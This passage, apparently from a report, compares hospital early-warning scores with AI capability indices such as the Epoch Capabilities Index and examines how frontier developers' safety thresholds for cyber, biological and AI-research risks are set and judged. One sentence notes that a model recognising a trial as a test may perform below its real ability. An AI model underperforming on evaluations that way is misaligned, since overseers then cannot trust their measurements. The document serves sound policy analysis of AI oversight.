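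The staff time that alerts take is easier to measure. A set of measurements takes about five minutes, so checking a patient hourly instead of every six hours would add 100 minutes of nursing a day and disturb the patient's sleep. Pankhurst and colleagues assumed that each alert takes an hour of a clinician's time. At that rate, responding to every total of 5 or more would require 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds, and also responding to a 3 on any single sign would raise this to 11. The real figures are lower because hospitals do not respond to every repeat alert, but responding to alerts would still leave clinicians less time for patients whose problems the score had missed.

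One alternative is to respond to a weak alarm with something that takes little staff time. Baeyens and colleagues recommend that a score of 3 on any one vital sign should prompt a nurse to recheck all the vital signs at once, without calling a doctor. Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital group, uses an algorithm that also includes laboratory results and other illnesses. It produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, and specially trained nurses reviewed them remotely before involving ward staff. Deaths within 30 days fell among the patients it identified, though this doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fewer alarms.

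### Patients whom the standard points mislead

Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much extra oxygen can make this dangerously worse. Doctors usually aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92 per cent in these patients, but the original score gave 3 points for anything up to 91 per cent and 2 more for receiving oxygen. A patient on oxygen with a saturation of 90 per cent, within the target range, therefore scored at least 5.

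The original points could also encourage harmful treatment. If staff turned up the oxygen until the patient reached 97 per cent, the total fell from 5 to 2 while the danger increased. In 2017 the College added a second oxygen scale for these patients.

| Patient receiving oxygen | Standard scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation of 90% (on target) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Saturation of 97% (too much oxygen) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

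The second scale would be dangerous for anyone else, because a patient with pneumonia and a saturation of 88 per cent would get no points for it. The College therefore restricts the scale to patients whose blood tests have confirmed the condition, and requires a competent clinician to make the decision and record it. The Swedish study found no difference in predictive power between the old and new scores, but it covered patients of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about patients with the condition.

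Other patients need more than a different oxygen scale. The College excludes children under 16 and pregnant women from NEWS because their bodies respond differently to illness, and it advises caution after spinal cord injuries, which can disturb pulse, temperature and blood pressure. Baeyens and colleagues tested a separate score for frail older people, with narrower normal ranges and points for pain and agitation. This score predicted deterioration better than NEWS (AUC 0.80 against 0.73), but was not significantly better for the most serious events.

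### Why hospitals could adjust the rule

Portsmouth had about three serious events a day, each within 24 hours of the measurements researchers used to predict it. Hurricane forecasters could judge their surge warnings against 21 US landfalls in a decade.

The studies also used data from hospitals that were not yet acting on the rules being tested. Portsmouth did not require a call when a single sign scored 3, and Birmingham recorded NEWS2 while its alerts still followed an older score. This matters because once staff treat every patient who sets off an alarm, a successful treatment looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

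Even with this much data, nobody has established the best threshold. The studies show how often an alarm precedes a serious event, but Pankhurst and colleagues found little evidence on how many lives the response saves. A hospital can therefore calculate that a single-sign alarm produces hundreds of extra calls for each event it catches, but not whether those calls are worth making.

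## How well one number describes AI capability

Hospital researchers could check an early-warning score against what happened to each patient in the next 24 hours. AI researchers have no comparable record of harm, so they usually judge a general score by how well it predicts results on particular tests. A single number predicts most of these results well. However, it can still predict poorly on a test of a dangerous capability, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) contains almost no tests of hacking.

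### How Epoch AI fits its index

The ECI puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the model's expected score depends on the gap between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the capability of model *m*, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*<sub>*b*</sub> is a slope. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88 per cent and one two units above scores 98 per cent. A benchmark therefore provides little information about models that are far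 too strong or too weak for it.

Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly. The researchers estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings:

1. Start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
2. Calculate the score that the formula predicts for each of the 1,324 results.
3. Adjust all the values together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for large values.
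4. Fix one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, because many different scales would otherwise fit equally well.

Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 150. It has since replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one.

The original fit was good, with the formula explaining an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The researchers also fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models and keeping the rest for validation. The R-squared, or share of variation explained, was 0.85. It was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Combining tests therefore seems to have reduced noise, as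 one would expect from the OECD handbook. But part of the match arises because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

The same paper states that one number cannot fully describe AI capability, but assumes for simplicity that it can. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

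The ECI has no explicit aggregation rule, but its fit still allows high scores on some benchmarks to offset low scores on others. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent on ten benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope, and its successor scores 90 per cent on one of them and 50 on the rest. Ignoring the small penalty, the capability value that best fits the successor predicts 54 per cent on every benchmark. The rise in capability is only about 7 per cent of what the improved benchmark alone would imply. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

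Choosing the benchmarks also implicitly weights them. The fit uses one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

### Looking for a second dimension

Principal component analysis can show how much a single number leaves out. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

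Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this to the index's data. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title calls this component "Claudiness".

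Other studies found a larger first component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both used scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent of each other.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first dimension |
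|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 or later | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The range from 50 to 90 per cent probably reflects the data as much as the models. Zhu counted the same model separately at different reasoning settings. Epoch AI used more varied tests and filled in missing scores from similar models, while Krakauer used only models with scores on all five tests. A different set of tests would give a different figure, so none of these figures is a fixed property of AI.

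Models that score well on benchmarks in one subject tend to score well on benchmarks in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

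Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that could be predicted from release date, which alone accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. The general factor's share of the variation common to all the benchmarks then fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the data are also compatible with a small rise. If the fall is real, a general score is better at telling this year's models from those of two years ago than at ranking models released in the same month. A developer deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last one is often comparing models released close together.

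Zhu also hid each benchmark in turn and predicted it from the rest. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The gain disappeared with another family of prediction methods, which fitted less well overall. So a second and third dimension add only a little. The average's typical error was nearly half a standard deviation, which is large for a model close to a threshold.

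*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used much more data and found clearer signs of separate abilities. It analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 open models. A general factor alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90, and adding a factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. The paper also found that as models grow larger, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. Most of these models are small variants of a few originals, so the result may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

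Krakauer suggests that AI abilities have recently become less correlated. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent across eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent across four models after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A real drop of this size would be a serious problem for a general score, but four models are too few to rule out chance, and Krakauer calls the conclusions provisional.

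### Uneven abilities can still fit on one scale

One number can work this well for systems known for their unevenness because these studies compare models with one another, and the unevenness is relative to people. The scores below are invented.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 30% | 80% |
| Model 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 60% |

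Each of the three models scores exactly 20 points lower on puzzles than on mathematics, so one number is enough to describe its performance on both. Yet all three are better than a typical person at mathematics and worse at puzzles.

Real models seem to follow this pattern to some extent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that the systems differed in overall level but had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. Language and general knowledge were among the strongest abilities, and planning actions was among the weakest.

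The argument for a general score is good if every model has nearly the same profile of abilities. Evaluators could then find out once which general score goes with a dangerous level of a particular ability, and afterward watch only the general score. This method would stop working if a developer changed a model's profile, for example by training it heavily on one subject.

A single capability scale works poorly when it includes people as well as AI models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. Because no single ranking can produce both results, the lab's researchers fitted four abilities instead of one, which predicted held-back scores much better. Models ranked above every human group,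 including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but on abstract puzzles they were probably above the average person and still below experts.

Data for estimating the extra dimensions are scarce, with only 6 per cent of the possible scores available. The four-ability version settled on one set of abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, and in those four the best models were still below the average person on puzzles. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, so that strength in one could not offset weakness in another, but it never settled on an answer.

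Sparse data are the main practical reason to use one number. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how outdated the models in academic studies are. It uses the ECI to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best one available at the time, and finds a median gap of 10.45 points. This comparison would not have been possible with separate profiles, because too few of the models had been run on the same tests.

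No statistical method can find an ability that nobody has tested. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point formally, and adds that an ability also stays hidden if the models in the sample hardly differ in it. One dominant component in today's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence about dangers those benchmarks don't test.

### A profile and an index for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed in January 2026 to measure unevenness directly. They express a model's result on each task as a distance from the human average:

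*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>) ÷ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, limited to the range from −3 to 3

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score on task *i*, *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the human average and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the human standard deviation. The list of these values is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index is their standard deviation across the *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

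*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z̄*)<sup>2</sup>]

The table gives the figures behind their comparison of two Gemini models.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Puzzle score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| *z* for mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* for puzzles | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
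| Average *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more at puzzles than at mathematics.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve at mathematics. The competition has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a *z* of only 2.50, which is 0.51 above the model's score. A perfect puzzle score gives a *z* of 1.57, which is 2.59 above the model's score. The index was therefore likely to fall as the models improved, whatever was happening to their other abilities. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, even though neither test could detect a weakness in it.

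Adding a third ability to the index could reverse its trend. If both models scored two standard deviations below people on that ability, the index would rise slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76. The human baselines also come from different kinds of people, since Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert.

Even with many tasks, a low index would not mean that a model is safe. A model three standard deviations above people at everything, including every dangerous task, has an index of 0. The profile avoids this problem because it shows the level of each ability. The limit of 3 keeps extreme values from dominating the index, but it also gives a model far beyond any human hacker the same value as one that is merely excellent. Evaluators would have to publish the values without the limit to show the difference.

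### Do dangerous abilities keep pace with the general score?

Whether a general score is a useful warning of a particular danger depends partly on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, and developers can only raise it as a whole. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all the abilities at once. Past benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, a dangerous ability could improve faster than the others as soon as somebody invested in it.

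The biology and chemistry data fit the deep view reasonably well. In the four-axis analysis, tests of knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons grouped with ordinary science tests. The best model scored 87.5 per cent on the biology test, compared with 60.5 per cent for human experts. These tests measure knowledge and are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The results suggest, however, that weapons-related knowledge rises with general scientific knowledge. Models do much better on science tests than on visual puzzles, so a score that averaged the two would understate this knowledge.

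Cyber ability has the best data. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cyber benchmarks to make a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a similar index to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was about seven months ahead of the earlier cyber trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

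This is evidence of a jump, but its size is disputed. *How good is Mythos?* pooled cyber evaluations differently and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, compared with 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. It calls these estimates very rough. Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which could explain part of the disagreement.

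The Cyber ECI also merges different skills. Most of its benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software, and the advance in that skill was clear. The evidence on finding new weaknesses was mixed. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

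Neither estimate shows that cyber ability grew faster than general ability. Both compare Mythos Preview with the trend in earlier cyber test results, and a model that had improved equally at everything would also be ahead of that trend. The domain scores can reveal a sudden jump in one field, but they can't show whether hacking ability has grown faster than everything else for years, because Epoch AI scales each score to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

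The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on whole attacks against simulated computer networks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a new version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of the institute's simulations.

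Steady general progress could produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, so a first success at such an attack does not have to mean that hacking ability has outpaced general ability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and every one must succeed. A model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time finishes the attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it finishes 67 per cent of the time. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on a general score, because a modest rise in the score could separate a model that almost never succeeds from one that usually does. Only a test of the attack itself would show at what score that change happens.

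Developers could also try to lower a dangerous ability, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of a model's training. In the deep world, much of the ability would remain, because it would come from general skills such as programming. In the contingent world, the hacking score could fall sharply while the general score hardly changed. Under a trigger based only on general capability, the developer would then get little credit for making the model safer.

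### What a zero on one axis would hide

Some proposed AI indices penalise uneven profiles deliberately. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates AI agents from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, use of tools and self-revision, which means improving themselves without human help. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean:

Index = (Π<sub>*x*</sub> *x*<sup>*w*<sub>*x*</sub></sup>)<sup>1/*W*</sup>

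Here *x* is the score on an axis, *w*<sub>*x*</sub> is its weight and *W* is the sum of the weights. If the score on any weighted axis is zero, the whole product is zero. Chojecki wants to measure progress towards general autonomy, so it makes sense that a system that plans brilliantly but has no memory should not score well.

The index would be a very poor measure of danger. The two lowest levels on Chojecki's scale are fixed office automation and AI agents that can plan and use several tools. Both have an index of zero because self-revision is zero at both levels. An agent could become excellent on every other axis, and perhaps good enough to run a cyberattack, while its index stayed at zero.

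The score can change abruptly when one axis rises just above zero. If a software agent has 0.95 on every other axis that counts and its self-revision rises from 0 to 0.01, the index goes from 0 to 0.49 under Chojecki's weights for software. An agent with 0.5 on everything would still rank slightly higher. The Human Development Index had a milder form of this problem when Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum, and a difference of a few cents had a large effect on the country's score.

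An agent can also score zero on an axis despite having some ability. Chojecki scores each axis between a lower and an upper reference point, and any result at or below the lower one counts as zero. The suggested lower point is usually the performance of a well-tuned language-model agent, so a system that does no better than that agent on one axis would get zero overall. On the axis for judging probabilities, a system gets zero if its forecasts are no better than a simple reference method's, but poor forecasting would not stop it from breaking into a network.

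On Chojecki's scale, an agent's level depends on both the index and separate requirements for each level. Evaluators must also publish the axis scores. One axis, the ability to act through a robot body, is optional and has no weight for software. Without that exception, every software-only system would score zero.

A later version, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), makes the separate scores primary and the single number optional. This removes the zero problem, but each score is the system's worst result on any set of tests for that ability, and the system must pass a threshold on every ability to reach a level. Both rules depend on the lowest value, which suits certifying that a system is dependable but is too lenient for judging danger, because an attacker can choose a task the system does well.

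## How AI capability triggers are written, and proposals to tie them to one number

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide when to strengthen safeguards by setting a separate threshold for each of several dangers. None of them uses an overall index. General capability matters mainly for the threshold on automated AI research, which all three companies define by how fast AI is progressing. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its version of that threshold.

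### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

The table paraphrases the main thresholds. The Anthropic column follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The other columns follow OpenAI's April 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, the versions that Anterola and colleagues quoted in July 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
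|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | significant help for people with basic technical training | "High": meaningful help for novices | enough help for people with low to medium resources to cause severe additional harm |
| Novel weapons | replaces the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering or synthesis itself | none |
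| Cyberattacks | none | "High": automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. "Critical": does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm |
| Automated AI research | progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI, or models that could replace all the company's researchers | "Critical": a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | progress substantially faster than in the past, after developers used the model to speed up their work |

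A model that crosses any one threshold calls for stronger safeguards, even if it is weak at everything else. Anthropic has a further threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. It depends partly on how people use a model, since it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

A list of dangers can leave one out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that automated cyberattacks could pose serious risks but set no threshold for them. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, and version 3.4 has not restored it.

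The gap mattered within weeks. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High", added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of "High", but nothing in Anthropic's policy required a response. Anthropic could still choose to restrict the model, but outsiders had no written threshold to hold it to.

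They propose a common minimum threshold for cyber ability. Any model that completes the simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards. Both models would have met this threshold. The number covers one danger and measures something close to the danger itself.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is harder to check because it depends on expected harm. Applying it requires estimating how many attacks a model would make possible, how often they would succeed and how much damage each would do. Anterola and colleagues calculated $67.9 billion of extra damage a year if the most advanced models were openly available to paying customers, using inputs they describe as illustrative. Even their starting point, the damage that cybercrime does without AI, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

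Anthropic has also changed what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. One of the firmer obligations is that once a model crosses the threshold for AI research, an outside reviewer must examine any risk report from which Anthropic has removed important information.

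### The zone of ambiguity

When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it.

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because producing a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

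Anterola and colleagues collected results that illustrate the problem. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22. Anthropic also runs trials to measure how much a model improves the laboratory protocols people write. Claude Opus 4 raised protocol scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and their results had no margins of error, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 means very little. A model that recognises a trial as a test may also perform below its real ability.

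Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted before they were sure that a model had reached a trigger. Anthropic applied its stronger biological safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" without definitive evidence. Acting early makes it less likely that a dangerous capability will be missed. But Anthropic notes that its uncertainty gives it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

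The wording of a threshold can be as unclear as the tests for it. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons, so its own models might already have met its threshold. It considered that reading too literal and revised the threshold the next month to follow the threat more closely, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is a clearer criterion.

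Other companies' policies are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of them, and none scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The grades cover written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. In February it decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out that the model had reached it required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic published that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. One reason was the report's use of a survey about how people used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its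 questions.

### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three model generations, without such help.
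2. Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The first condition needs a single number, because judging whether overall progress has doubled requires some measure of overall capability. The policy does not name a measure. In practice, Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, using a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch AI's.

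Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. Twice that pace means two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which would normally take three years.

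Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If labour and experiments matter equally, finding improvements three times as fast takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic clarified in April that its threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. A company could therefore triple its researchers' productivity and still be well below the threshold.

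### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

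*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. That share would meet the policy's requirement that AI account for a substantial part of the acceleration. But the threshold of 2 falls in the middle of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the index alone could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

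People who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed" for July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

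On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but said this was uncertain. The next day it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the assessment was about one model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

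Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores improve only after researchers have done the work behind them, so a trigger that depends on scores will fire late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

However, outsiders cannot check a company's expectations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Zinner adds that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, and that the filing did not give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met before its observations required it, but another company with the same wording could use that discretion to delay a declaration.

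Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do at this point, including keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats. In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Computing power as a legal trigger

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training computation instead. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. These figures help determine which developers have duties, but the developers write most of the capability thresholds themselves. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

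The same amount of computation also produces more capable models every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. California's threshold would then exclude models as capable as some it covers now.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

A critic of OpenAI's policy has proposed replacing its AI-research threshold with a limit on METR's time-horizon measure. The current threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before reaching the threshold. OpenAI also does not define the "generational" improvement mentioned in the threshold.

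Under the proposal, developers would halt when a model's 50 per cent time horizon reached two months, as measured by an independent body. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. According to the proposal, the exact figure is arbitrary, and the important thing is to commit to one in advance.

Even this simple rule is ambiguous, because "two months" could mean two months of full-time work (about 350 hours) or two calendar months (about 1,460 hours). Under the proposal's assumption that the time horizon doubles every three and a half months, the difference would move the halt by about seven months.

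Measuring such a long time horizon would also be expensive. Evaluators would have to pay people to do tasks that take around two months each. Having three people each do twenty tasks would take ten years of labour. Anterola and colleagues found that by May 2026 METR's test had only a few tasks left that the best models could not complete. An evaluator could estimate a two-month horizon by extending the trend from shorter tasks, but then whether a company had to stop would depend on an extrapolation.

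The limit was meant for AI research. A model could give dangerous help with biology long before its time horizon on software tasks reached two months.

### Five times the trend for three months

To tie the AI-research threshold to the ECI, Anterola and colleagues first looked for a rule that all three companies had in effect already accepted. Anthropic's doubled pace produces 24 months' progress in 12 months, and OpenAI's fivefold pace produces 15 months' progress in three months, so each gives 12 months more progress than usual. They chose the fivefold version as a minimum, and Google DeepMind's vaguer wording is compatible with it.

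The rule compares a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

*r* = (*C*<sub>new</sub> − *C*<sub>old</sub>) ÷ (*t*<sub>new</sub> − *t*<sub>old</sub>)

*C* is a model's index score and *t* is its release date. A company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times the past trend and the two releases are at least three months apart. The past trend is calculated over a fixed period, because otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising the threshold.

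The table applies the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026. The first three rows use the comparisons in the proposal, and the last row covers a longer period.

| Comparison (index scores) | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 (145) to Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
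| Opus 4.6 (152) to Mythos Preview (161) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) to Mythos Preview (161) | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.26 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the rule uses Opus 4.5. The result, 2.66, is well below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

The result exceeds a doubling, but that would not have been enough to meet Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic counts a doubling over a year, and these models were little more than four months apart. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. Mythos Preview may have been a larger model than its predecessors, and if so, extra computing power could explain part of the jump. Progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 was also slower than the trend (last row), so some of the jump made up for that earlier shortfall.

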